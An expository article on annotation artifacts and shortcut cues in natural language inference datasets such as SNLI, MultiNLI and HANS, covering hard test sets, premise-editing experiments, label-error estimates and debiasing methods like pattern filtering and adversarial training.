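If the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.75 and the gold label is entailment, the score is at least 0.75. With the threshold at 0.7, the test also includes 999 SNLI items. Labeling one of them correctly requires treating "not standing" and "sitting" as the same state. Both the word "not" and the pairing of "sitting" with "standing" misleadingly suggest contradiction.

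This method uses natural sentences, as the surface-pattern hard set does, but it also covers cues that involve the premise. To see whether it measures a model's use of word order, Nie and colleagues compared ESIM with two weakened versions.

| Model | All mismatched items | Compositionality test |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| ESIM trained on sentences with shuffled words | 74.2% | 41.8% |
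| ESIM without its word-order layers | 69.8% | 32.3% |
| Most common label | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| Human annotators | 89.3% | 84.5% |

Without its word-order layers, ESIM scored 6 points lower on the full data and 16 points lower on the selected items. Part of this difference comes from the selection method, because the items were selected using a classifier that ignores word order, and similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. The set's small size also limits finer comparisons. Nie and colleagues credit a version of ESIM that uses grammatical trees with better compositional understanding, but its lead was 2.3 points, or about 15 items, which could easily be chance.

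### Cues in the hypothesis and cues between the sentences

Some cues, such as "There are no", appear in the hypothesis alone, while others, such as word overlap, involve both the premise and the hypothesis. A model that doesn't rely on one kind of cue can still rely on the other.

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "no" or "never" and answers every other item correctly. It would get every HANS item right, because the HANS hypotheses are affirmative statements like "The actor danced", but it would fail on surface-pattern items that contain those words and are not contradictions. Now suppose a second model ignores those words but answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word in the hypothesis. It would score only 50% on HANS, but it could do well on the surface-pattern set if few of those items had complete overlap.

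Real models show a similar separation. In the 2020 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, ESIM beat InferSent by 11 points on PI-SP, the hard set of 371 items, but scored 4 points lower on HANS, where both were close to chance. Training that discouraged BERT-base from using word overlap raised its HANS score from 63.8% to 71.0%, while its PI-SP score fell from 73.9% to 70.1%. The drop is 14 items and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that making the model rely less on word overlap also made it rely less on surface patterns.

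To find which adversarial sets rank models similarly, Liu and colleagues also computed the correlation between scores on each pair of datasets across the benchmark's 30 training runs, three for each of ten models. HANS correlated more strongly with the compositionality test and a set that swaps premises and hypotheses than with the other sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that all three involve relations between naturally occurring sentences, although the HANS sentences come from templates. HANS had a low correlation with a set that combines antonym items from Naik and colleagues and from Glockner and colleagues.

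These correlations are weak evidence that two sets measure the same thing, because better models tend to do better on everything. Across the ten models' median scores in the benchmark, PI-SP has a correlation of 0.90 with HANS, but 0.99 with ordinary accuracy on the mismatched data. The models also fall into two groups, six pretrained models and four older systems. The correlation between PI-SP and HANS is 0.76 within the pretrained group and −0.28 within the older one. Groups this small can't give reliable estimates, but they show how much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the groups.

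The 30 runs are also not 30 independent models, and three runs are few for a test as unstable as HANS. Zhou and colleagues instead compared datasets by following each model's scores during training. Scores on SNLI and the two MultiNLI sets rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but they correlated only weakly with scores on the adversarial sets. Two datasets can therefore rank different models similarly even if a model's scores on them don't improve together during training.

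### Do models fail because the sentences are odd?

People don't normally end a sentence with "and false is not true". A model may fail on such input because it is unlike the training data, even if the model uses no shortcut.

Naik and colleagues checked whether the additions confused people. Annotators agreed with the gold labels on 91% of sampled items from the word overlap test and 85% from the test with long premises, similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI items. Wrong gold labels therefore probably don't explain the drop. The check doesn't rule out that models fail because the sentences are unlike their training data, since people can recognize an irrelevant remark without having practiced on similar ones.

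A better check compares a misleading addition with an equally odd one that contains no strong cue. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, on SNLI hypotheses with a single word added to the front. Some of the words were random. Others were strong cues, such as "nobody" and "cats", found by searching for words that push a model toward a wrong answer.

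| Gold label | Unedited | Random word | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

For entailed items, a random word accounts for 19 points of a 64-point drop, so oddness explains less than a third of it. For neutral items, oddness explains almost none of the drop. One weakness of the comparison is that a premise about a woman buying food does not clearly entail "nobody a woman makes a purchase", though this is less of a problem with a word like "cats".

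HANS has a built-in control of this kind. Its entailed and non-entailed items use the same vocabulary and similarly stilted sentences, yet models get nearly all of the entailed ones right. If the models were generally confused, they would probably make errors in both halves. Human errors were balanced, with crowdworkers getting 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed ones right. Three linguists averaged 97%. Models also make the same mistake on natural text. All 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained got a MultiNLI item wrong in which a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, while the hypothesis swaps the two animals' names.

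Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a different check, called inoculation. They fine-tune a trained model on a small number of challenge examples, then test it on both the original and the challenge data. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the model may be unable to handle them. If its score on the original data falls, the two datasets may conflict, for instance because one contains cues that the other doesn't.

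Fine-tuning on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap on the word overlap and negation tests, with little loss on MultiNLI. It barely helped with spelling errors or long premises. On the numerical test, 100 examples closed the entire gap but reduced accuracy on MultiNLI. The three simple rules make it doubtful that ESIM had learned arithmetic. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off for inference from tables, where fine-tuning on a few hundred edited examples improved results on edited items but lowered them on the original tests.

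Quick recovery can also mean that a model has only learned to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple neural network after adding a copy of every training item with "and false is not true" at the end. It then scored 70.4% on the mismatched negation test, about the same as on unedited data, but only 49.3% when the added phrase was "green is not red". The objection about odd input therefore has considerable force for tautologies, because both the failure and the improvement from retraining depend on the particular wording.

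Retraining on HANS-like items gave more mixed results. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 items from all the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training data, BERT scored almost 100% on new items from those templates. When they withheld some templates from training, BERT did well on several of them, including sentences that begin with "probably" or "certainly", but it got none of the entailed passive sentences right. The training data still contained non-entailed passives, and BERT had apparently learned to predict non-entailment whenever the premise was passive.

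## Does a low score show that the model ignores the premise?

RoBERTa-base must have used the premises to get 81% of MultiNLI's surface-pattern hard items right, because the listed patterns all point to wrong labels on those items. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model can rely on a cue and still use the premise. Some of its errors may also come from wrong gold labels or difficult inferences.

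### Having a cue, using it and relying on it alone

Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The dataset contains a cue | Word statistics, or a hypothesis-only model that beats the majority-class baseline |
| A model trained on both sentences uses the cue | Its answers change when researchers add or remove the cue without changing the correct label |
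| The model uses the cue in place of the premise | Its answers stay the same when researchers change the premise so that another label is correct |

The gap between easy and hard items suggests that a model uses the cues, but the items may also differ in other ways. Verma and Agarwal's experiment gives more direct evidence, since adding a misleading word to the front of an SNLI hypothesis hurt performance far more than adding a random one. Neither result shows that a model ignores the premise.

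A model could use both the premise and the cue. Suppose, for example, that only entailment and contradiction are possible, and that the wording of a hypothesis favors contradiction by 9 to 1. The model multiplies these odds by the odds it gets from comparing the two sentences. If the comparison favors entailment by 20 to 1, the model answers "entailment", because 20 is greater than 9. If the comparison favors entailment by only 5 to 1, the model answers "contradiction". It uses the premise both times, but the cue determines the answer when the comparison gives weaker odds. This strategy is sensible on ordinary MultiNLI data, where the cue is usually right, but it lowers accuracy on the hard set.

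### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model responds to a change in the premise when the hypothesis stays the same. Their RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned on complete SNLI pairs scored 91% on the test set, and another fine-tuned on hypotheses alone scored 70%. The first model was usually more confident in the correct label than the second, which was initial evidence that it used the premise.

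They then looked for items likely to contain a cue. An item qualified if the hypothesis-only model labeled it correctly, or if a simple classifier using words and short phrases from both sentences did. For each of the six possible changes of label, such as from entailment to neutral, they drew 50 qualifying items and rewrote the premises to make the new label correct.

In one item, the original premise has a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." This is a contradiction. The edited premise has the girl sitting on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis an entailment. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two people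 always agree.)

The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary RoBERTa model on the edited pairs.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average score is 73%. A model that answered from the hypothesis alone would have repeated its original answer, which would nearly always be wrong after the edit. The simple classifier scored only 16%, so the edits did not reveal the new label through obvious words.

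Srikanth and Rudinger found a similar result for a related task, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. They kept the third sentence, which contained the cues, and edited the hypothesis to reverse the label. RoBERTa got about 75% of the 300 edited items right, compared with 50% for guessing.

They conclude that models trained on data with artifacts can still learn to use the context. The results support this, but they don't show that the cues had no effect. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, the model was right only 42% of the time. With 50 items, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so this accuracy is clearly worse than the other five results. The model may have still relied on a cue for "neutral", such as an added purpose or detail, or it may have failed to recognize that the new premise established every part of the hypothesis.

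The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it has no comparison group of edited items without cues. For the same reason, the drop from 91% on ordinary test items to 73% on edited ones does not measure the effect of the cues. Some of the edited premises may require a harder inference.

### Swapping in a random premise

Writing edits by hand limits the size of a study. Elazar and colleagues automated the edits by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen item. Two unrelated sentences should normally be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They called the percentage of answers that change the model's attentiveness, and averaged it over five random replacements for each item. They excluded items the model had originally labeled neutral, since the correct answer would usually stay the same.

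They applied the method to ten datasets covering NLI, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. For each dataset, they checked 50 of the random pairs by hand. All 50 MultiNLI pairs were neutral, as intended. They left out SNLI because only 70% of its pairs were neutral. Many SNLI captions describe a man, a woman or a child, and annotators assume that both sentences refer to the same person.

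Attentiveness was between 47% and 82% on MultiNLI, compared with 97% to 100% on RTE, which only separates entailment from non-entailment.

| Model family | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, large | Attentiveness, base | Attentiveness, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8% | 89.3% | 81.3% | 71.5% |
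| T5-1.1 | 60.9% | 90.5% | 46.9% | 79.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 77.1% |

In five of the six families, the large model was more accurate on MultiNLI than the base model but less responsive to changes in the premise. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to such changes.

A strong cue in the data does not guarantee that a model will rely on it. In reading comprehension, models that received only part of the input beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, a larger margin than on MultiNLI, yet models trained on the full input had attentiveness scores above 95%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on cues depends on the task and dataset, and that a hypothesis-only score predicts it poorly.

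Their measure has a weakness on MultiNLI, where a model may have learned to call unrelated sentences contradictions. An easy way to write a contradiction is to describe a different situation. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) point out in *Grounded Textual Entailment* that SNLI labels such pairs as contradictions, as when the premise describes someone surfing and the hypothesis describes a woman trying to sleep. A model could read a random new premise, detect that it is unrelated to the hypothesis, and still answer "contradiction". Reporting separate figures for entailment and contradiction would help, because an unrelated premise gives a model no such reason to answer "entailment".

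A retraining experiment fits this explanation. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences labeled neutral to T5-large's training data, the model's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The earlier attentiveness score may have come more from a lack of practice with unrelated pairs than from an inability to use a premise. But the model may have learned to recognize unrelated pairs without getting better at ordinary inference.

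A high attentiveness score can be misleading too. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share most of their words would still fail on HANS, even though it would almost always change its answer after a random swap, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

The two studies report similar figures for RoBERTa-base, even though they seem to disagree. The model gave the new correct label for 73% of the edited SNLI pairs and changed its answer for 73% of the random MultiNLI pairs. The studies used different data and scoring, so the match is partly a coincidence. Both results are far from what one would expect of a model that ignored the premise, but cues could still have influenced many of RoBERTa-base's answers.

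### Cues that a hypothesis-only model cannot find

Even a model that always responds to the premise may be using it in a shallow way. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* illustrates this with an artificial version of SNLI that puts one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two code words together determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
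|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every label occurs once in each row and once in each column. If all nine combinations are equally common, each label has a probability of one third given any single code word, such as B in the hypothesis. A model that gets only one of the sentences therefore learns nothing about the label from the code, but a model that gets both can memorize the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding the sentences.

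A model that relies on code words would also respond to a changed premise if the new premise contained the right code word. Premise-editing studies can therefore show that a model uses the premise, but not that it uses the premise's meaning. The simple classifier's low score in Srikanth and Rudinger's study partly addresses this problem, because it makes it less likely that obvious words in the edited premises gave away the new labels.

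The real SNLI contains a weaker cue of this kind. A BERT model trained only on hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise to its input raised accuracy to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a model given both full sentences. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. The noun thus helped with items that would count as free of cues in a classifier-detected hard set.

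In one example, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera", and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. The model wrongly answered "entailment" when given only the hypothesis, but changed its answer to "contradiction" when the word "camera" was added. The most similar training items included other children who smile at a camera in the premise and cry in the hypothesis. "Camera" doesn't conflict with crying, but it is a useful hint because people in photographs tend to smile at cameras.

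*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* treats the extra noun as an artifact because it appears useless to people. This is convincing for "camera" but less so for other nouns. In one item, the premise describes a boy playing with a toy train, and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The word "train" is real but incomplete evidence for that hypothesis. The 15% figure is therefore a better measure of the benefit of one premise word than of the share of hard items that a model can solve by cheating.

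The surface-pattern hard set has the same limitation. Relying on a shallow feature of the premise could lead a model to either the right or the wrong answer on a hard item.

### How wrong labels collect in the hard set

A model can also lose points on the hard set when a gold label is wrong. Such errors would create a score gap between easy and hard items even for the ideal, unbiased model that Liu and colleagues have in mind.

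As an invented example, suppose that the patterns in each easy or hard item suggest just one label, and that 4% of the gold labels are wrong at random, split evenly between the two wrong labels. If the patterns suggest the true label, any error moves the item from the easy set to the hard set. If they suggest a wrong label, half of the errors move the item from the hard set to the easy set, and the rest leave it in the hard set with the other wrong label.

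Let E be the number of items whose patterns suggest the true label, and H the number whose patterns don't. The mismatched data have 1,085 easy items and 371 hard ones, so:

E + H = 1,456

0.04E + 0.98H = 371

The solution is E ≈ 1,123 and H ≈ 333. The hard set would contain about 52 mislabeled items out of 371 (0.04 × 1,123 + 0.02 × 333), and the easy set about 7 out of 1,085 (0.02 × 333). A perfect model would score 86% on the hard items and 99% on the easy ones.

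| Assumed error rate | Mislabeled hard items | Mislabeled easy items | Perfect model, hard | Perfect model, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 2 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 26 | 4 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 52 | 7 | 86% | 99.4% |

Label errors are concentrated in the hard set because it is small, and mislabeled items from the much larger group whose surface patterns predict the right label can end up in it. If 4% of labels were wrong, a perfect model would have a gap of 13 points, close to RoBERTa-base's 15. InferSent's gap of 38 points would still need another explanation.

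The actual scores put a rough limit on random label errors. In the 2020 benchmark, RoBERTa-large, trained on four datasets together, got 83.8% of the hard items right. Unless it reproduced some of the wrong labels, at most about 16% of the hard set's gold labels can be wrong, which corresponds in this illustration to an overall error rate of a little under 5%.

### Measured errors and disagreements

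Williams and colleagues report that an individual annotator's vote matches MultiNLI's gold label 88.7% of the time. The gold label is set by majority vote, which is meant to correct individual mistakes, so this figure does not mean that 11% of the gold labels are wrong. But when the vote was three to two, replacing one annotator could have changed the label.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 items from the matched development set whose gold label had received just three votes. Workers had to pass a test first and were checked regularly afterward. The new majority label differed from the old one on 31.8% of these items, or about 5% of the whole development set.

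Some of the old labels look like mistakes. In an item from SNLI, which Nie and colleagues also relabeled, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five votes were for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones were for neutral. Other items have no clear answer. The new votes split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

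The 5% figure is close to the 4% in the illustration, but it includes items whose majority label changed by a narrow margin, where neither label is clearly wrong. It also leaves out any errors among the items with four or five matching votes, which the new workers did not label.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement in 500 of these low-agreement MultiNLI items. Four annotators labeled the items and explained every label they chose. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

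In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Annotators chose all three labels, but the two who chose entailment and contradiction later rejected their own reasoning, which left only neutral. Of the 500 items, 37.6% had at least one error of this kind, a label that did not survive its annotator's own review. This is not the error rate of MultiNLI's gold labels, because the items were unusually contentious and the errors were in the new annotations. Even with the errors removed, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so many items have more than one defensible answer.

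People can reasonably disagree even about items whose original labels were unanimous. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a study that included 12 such items from MultiNLI, which the researchers had planned to use to catch careless workers. New annotators disagreed about these items too, and gave legitimate reasons.

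Models do especially badly on items whose labels people disagree about. Nie and colleagues found that strong models were almost perfect on items with high agreement and barely better than chance on those with low agreement. According to *MERGE* (2025), all the models in one comparison got the same 30 items wrong, and human labels varied widely for about two thirds of them.

The hard set may well contain an unusual number of disputed items. A worker who was asked for a contradiction might write a sentence with "never", and the other voters might label it neutral. The gold label then differs from the one the pattern suggests, so the item is hard. The majority overruled the writer on 5.6% of all pairs. If patterns tend to match the label the writer intended, the same arithmetic as before gives about 73 such items in the hard set, a fifth of that set, but only about 9 in the easy set. Their gold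 labels may be correct, but none of them can have a unanimous vote. Researchers can check this estimate because the development files include all five votes.

### Are the hard labels really worse?

The direct evidence suggests a smaller problem than the illustration does. Vu and colleagues checked 527 pairs from SNLI's test set, including 176 from the classifier-detected hard set. They judged the gold label wrong for 7% of entailments, 16% of contradictions and 2% of neutral pairs. In the hard set, the figures were 6%, 10% and 1%. Weighted by the number of pairs with each label, the averages are about 8% for the whole sample and 6% for the hard part.

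If labeling errors were random, the hard set should have had a much higher error rate. A random error usually makes a correct prediction by the hypothesis-only classifier look wrong, which puts the item in the hard set. With an overall error rate of 8%, roughly one hard item in five would be mislabeled, or more than 30 of the 176, but the check found about 10.

Real label errors must therefore often agree with the cues. A person writing a contradiction may use a word typical of contradictions, and the voters may accept the label even if the two sentences are merely unrelated. The item is then easy because the cue matches its wrong label. SNLI's high error rate for contradictions fits this account, although that rate partly depends on whether the checkers accepted SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene.

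Human scores also suggest that hard items are mostly answerable. Human accuracy was about 5 points lower on the compositionality test than on the full mismatched data, while ESIM's was 28 points lower.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) found a similar contrast after filtering SNLI with an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite trains simple classifiers on many random subsets of the data, using features from RoBERTa, and measures how often they correctly predict each item they weren't trained on. It then removes the most predictable items and repeats. The filtered training set had 182,000 items, a third of the original. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human performance remained high. The filter probably kept many mislabeled items, since these are hard to predict, but people could not have done well if most of the remaining items were mislabeled.

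None of these checks covered the 371 surface-pattern items, so the rate of label errors among them is unknown. Wrong or disputed labels could plausibly account for several points of RoBERTa's 15-point gap on MultiNLI, but only a small part of the older models' gaps.

### A model that never saw MultiNLI's patterns

A result in the 2020 benchmark complicates the usual reading of the hard set. Liu and colleagues selected the set's patterns from MultiNLI's training data, so these patterns should be most likely to mislead a model trained on that data. But some of the RoBERTa-base models they trained on other NLI datasets did much worse.

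| Training data | All mismatched items | Surface-pattern hard set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87.4% | 80.9% | 6.5 |
| SNLI | 79.9% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| Adversarial NLI | 78.5% | 60.6% | 17.9 |
| Diverse NLI | 47.0% | 48.2% | −1.2 |
| All four datasets | 87.7% | 81.7% | 6.0 |

The model trained only on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model, saw no MultiNLI hypotheses during fine-tuning. It still scored 18 points lower on the hard set than on the full mismatched data. The margin of error for the hard score is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

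One possible explanation is that the datasets share cues. Adversarial NLI's writers also received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, and *Adversarial NLI* acknowledges that its contradictions might contain more negation. Trying to fool a model did not remove all such habits from the training data. Writers could try several times, and the training set also includes the attempts that the model labeled correctly. The model disagreed with the writer's label on only about 19% of the hypotheses.

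There is direct evidence that some of these cues carry over from one dataset to another. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses of Adversarial NLI scored 54.5% on the hypotheses in MultiNLI's mismatched set, against a majority-class baseline of about 35%. Some of this gain may come from judging whether a hypothesis is plausible, but a model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction would also do well.

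The results for Diverse NLI are weak evidence for this explanation. Programs converted its items from other language tasks, so its hypotheses should show fewer of the habits people have when they write a sentence to fit a given label. The model trained on it did no worse on the hard set than on the full data. However, it scored poorly on both, and its training data did not distinguish neutral pairs from contradictions.

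Label errors cannot account for much of the result, because every model in the table was scored against the same gold labels. Suppose that 52 of the 371 labels are wrong, as in the illustration, and that both models were marked wrong on all 52. On the remaining 319 items, the model trained on MultiNLI would have scored 94% and the one trained on Adversarial NLI about 70%, a larger difference than on the full set.

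Systematic labeling habits could matter more than random errors. A model trained on MultiNLI, unlike one trained on other data, can learn how MultiNLI's workers usually label doubtful cases. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) cites evidence that models learn such habits. On some language tasks, the models scored lower on items with unanimous labels than on the full test set, although unanimous items should be clearer. Adversarial NLI's labels also appear less settled. *NOPE* (2021) reports unanimous agreement on 41.6% of its items, compared with 58.2% for MultiNLI, and no majority on 13.0%, compared with 1.8%.

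The hard items may also need more difficult inferences. For example, "There are no hotels on the island" is easier to recognize as contradicting a premise about two hotels than as following from a premise in which the only hotel closed and nobody opened another. A generally weaker model would lose more points on such items, whatever cues it had learned.

Comparison with ESIM, an older model trained on MultiNLI, suggests that general ability explains a large part of the result. On the full mismatched data, ESIM scored 77.3%, about the same as the RoBERTa model trained on Adversarial NLI. On the hard set, ESIM scored 66.3% and the RoBERTa model scored 5.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But ESIM had also learned MultiNLI's cues, so the comparison cannot show how difficult the hard items would be for a model that had not learned them.

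MultiNLI's training data include exceptions to its surface patterns. For example, 7.6% of the examples containing "there are no" have a label other than contradiction, and a model can use these to learn when the usual association fails. This may be why the model trained on MultiNLI did best on a test set designed to exploit MultiNLI's own patterns.

Shared cues and harder inferences therefore seem the most likely explanations, and the benchmark cannot separate them because it leaves out the easy items. If the model trained on Adversarial NLI had learned the same cues, its accuracy on the easy set should be well above the 79% it averaged on everything outside the hard set. Even that would not be conclusive, since the easy items may involve simpler inferences. A stronger test would pair the hypotheses of the hard items with new premises that make the suggested label correct and require inferences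 of similar difficulty.

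## Does training against the cues help models generalize?

Debiasing methods try to keep models from learning cues by changing the training data or the training procedure. They often raise scores on the test they were designed for. Gains on other datasets are usually small, and a method aimed at one kind of cue can lower scores on tests for another.

### Removing items that contain patterns

The most direct method is to remove training items that contain the patterns. In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues removed every item whose hypothesis contained a listed pattern, balanced the three labels, and trained models on the rest.

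Any model gets worse with less data, so they also trained on random samples of the same size and label balance. With the pattern threshold λ at 0.6, both kinds of training set contained 53.1% of MultiNLI.

| Model | Items removed | All mismatched items | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | At random | 69.0% | 92.7% | 53.4% | 39.3 |
| InferSent | With patterns | 67.5% | 80.9% | 59.7% | 21.2 |
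| DAM | At random | 68.3% | 91.8% | 52.5% | 39.3 |
| DAM | With patterns | 65.8% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 21.0 |
| ESIM | At random | 73.9% | 93.8% | 61.6% | 32.2 |
| ESIM | With patterns | 73.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 18.4 |

(*HypoNLI* prints a gap of 22.2 for ESIM with random removal, but the two scores differ by 32.2.)

InferSent's gap shrank by 18.1 points, of which 11.8 came from lower accuracy on easy items and only 6.3 from higher accuracy on hard ones. It answered about 128 fewer easy items correctly and about 23 more hard ones. The proportions are similar for the other two models. A gain of 5 or 6 points is near the smallest change detectable with 371 hard items, but it appears in all three models, so it is probably real.

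The drop in accuracy on easy items doesn't necessarily mean that pattern removal damaged the model, since a model that stops using a helpful cue should do worse on the items where the cue helped. On the 85% of items that are neither easy nor hard, InferSent's accuracy was nearly the same with random removal (66.6%) and pattern removal (66.1%), as calculated from the table. But pattern removal also left the model with no training on phrases such as "There are no", and the experiment can't separate the effect of this gap from the effect of relying less on cues.

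The random samples also indicate that models learn the patterns from little data. Trained on a random 4% of SNLI (about 22,000 items), ESIM scored 94.6% on the easy set but only 48.9% on the hard set. Training on all of SNLI added 3 points to the easy score and 19 to the hard one. Collecting less data of the same kind therefore doesn't help, because models can learn the cues from a small sample but need a large one to learn the exceptions.

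All of these tests use the same kind of pattern list to filter the training data and to select the hard items. They show that removing known patterns from the training data weakens the effect of those patterns, but not that models generalize better.

### The case against filtering

Filtering can reverse a cue, since removing contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of entailment or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this in 2018. They also objected that models learn real inferences from easy items, such as that a dog is an animal, and may not learn them if those items are removed.

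Liu and colleagues reply that most of their patterns contain several words. They remove sentences with "There are no" or "no # on", rather than every sentence with "no". They expect a word like "dog" to survive unless the threshold is as low as 0.5.

This avoids a reversed cue only if the patterns don't cover too many hypotheses. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain negation and 480 of them are contradictions, the same proportion as in MultiNLI's development data. If 300 contain a listed pattern and 92% of those are contradictions, removing them leaves 204 contradictions among 700 hypotheses, or 29%, which is close to an even split among the three labels. If the patterns cover 450 hypotheses at the same 92% rate, removing them leaves 66 contradictions among 550, or 12%, and negation becomes a cue against contradiction.

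The reply is also weaker for SNLI, where single words are often strong enough cues to be listed. "No" suggests contradiction in 82.7% of cases, so the filter removes every hypothesis containing it even at λ = 0.8. "Animal", the word in Gururangan and colleagues' example, suggests entailment in 68.5% of cases, so hypotheses containing it are removed at λ = 0.6.

A model may even use a cue that its training data doesn't contain. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, studied SWAG, a dataset in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. A classifier that used only word overlap scored 26%, about the same as guessing. They trained BERT on SWAG and then replaced one wrong continuation with a near copy of the first sentence. BERT's accuracy was 81.1% on the ordinary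 items, but 18.3% when the copy had an opposite verb and 7.9% when it had a different name. BERT's preference for shared words must have had a source other than a correlation in SWAG, perhaps pretraining.

Schwartz and Stanovsky see filtering as an arms race in which dataset builders remove the examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then pick up subtler regularities in the remaining ones. The first models tested on HellaSWAG, a more heavily filtered successor to SWAG, scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering removes some misleading correlations and can improve generalization, but they object to the goal of removing all such correlations, since a dataset balanced for every combination of words would contain nothing to learn.

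They would rather add training examples in which context, such as negation or sarcasm, changes a word's usual meaning, and let models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence. A model that must choose between two labels can do no better than guess from words like "great".

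Dataset builders can also replace easy items instead of just deleting them. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, flagged items that a word-count classifier or a DeBERTa model could solve, then generated new versions under stricter instructions. This is close to Gururangan and colleagues' recommendation to flag overused strategies while the data are still being collected.

### Training against a hypothesis-only discriminator

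Adversarial training keeps all the data and tries to stop the model from storing the cue. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from the idea that a model should predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. The hypothesis alone can't solve that task. By Bayes' rule, with P for the premise, H for the hypothesis and y for the label:

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

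They treat the middle term as a constant. What remains is the usual training objective minus a penalty for how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. A small hypothesis-only classifier, the discriminator, estimates the penalty during training:

1. One encoder turns the premise into a vector u, and another turns the hypothesis into a vector v.
2. The main classifier predicts the label from u and v, and the discriminator predicts it from v alone.
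3. The discriminator's weights change to make its predictions better.
4. The discriminator's error signal also goes back to the hypothesis encoder, but with its sign reversed, so the encoder changes to make those predictions worse.
5. After training, the researchers discard the discriminator.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues write the same contest as a single formula, in which the encoders and the main classifier C minimize a quantity that the discriminator D maximizes:

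average of [ γ log p_D(y | v) − log p_C(y | u, v) ]

A larger γ makes the penalty stronger. The method needs a separate vector for the hypothesis, so it suits InferSent better than models such as BERT, which process both sentences together. An encoder trained to hide hints about the label may also lose part of the meaning, because words like "not" both hint at the label and help determine it.

Liu and colleagues added two refinements. "Guidance" puts more weight on items with listed patterns when training the discriminator, and more on items without them when training the classifier. "Dynamic weights" raise these weights whenever the gap between accuracy on easy and hard development items exceeds a target. The table compares the results for InferSent on MultiNLI with those of pattern removal.

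| Training method | All mismatched items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 92.7% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial | 68.8% | 91.1% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial, guidance | 68.0% | 87.9% | 55.3% |
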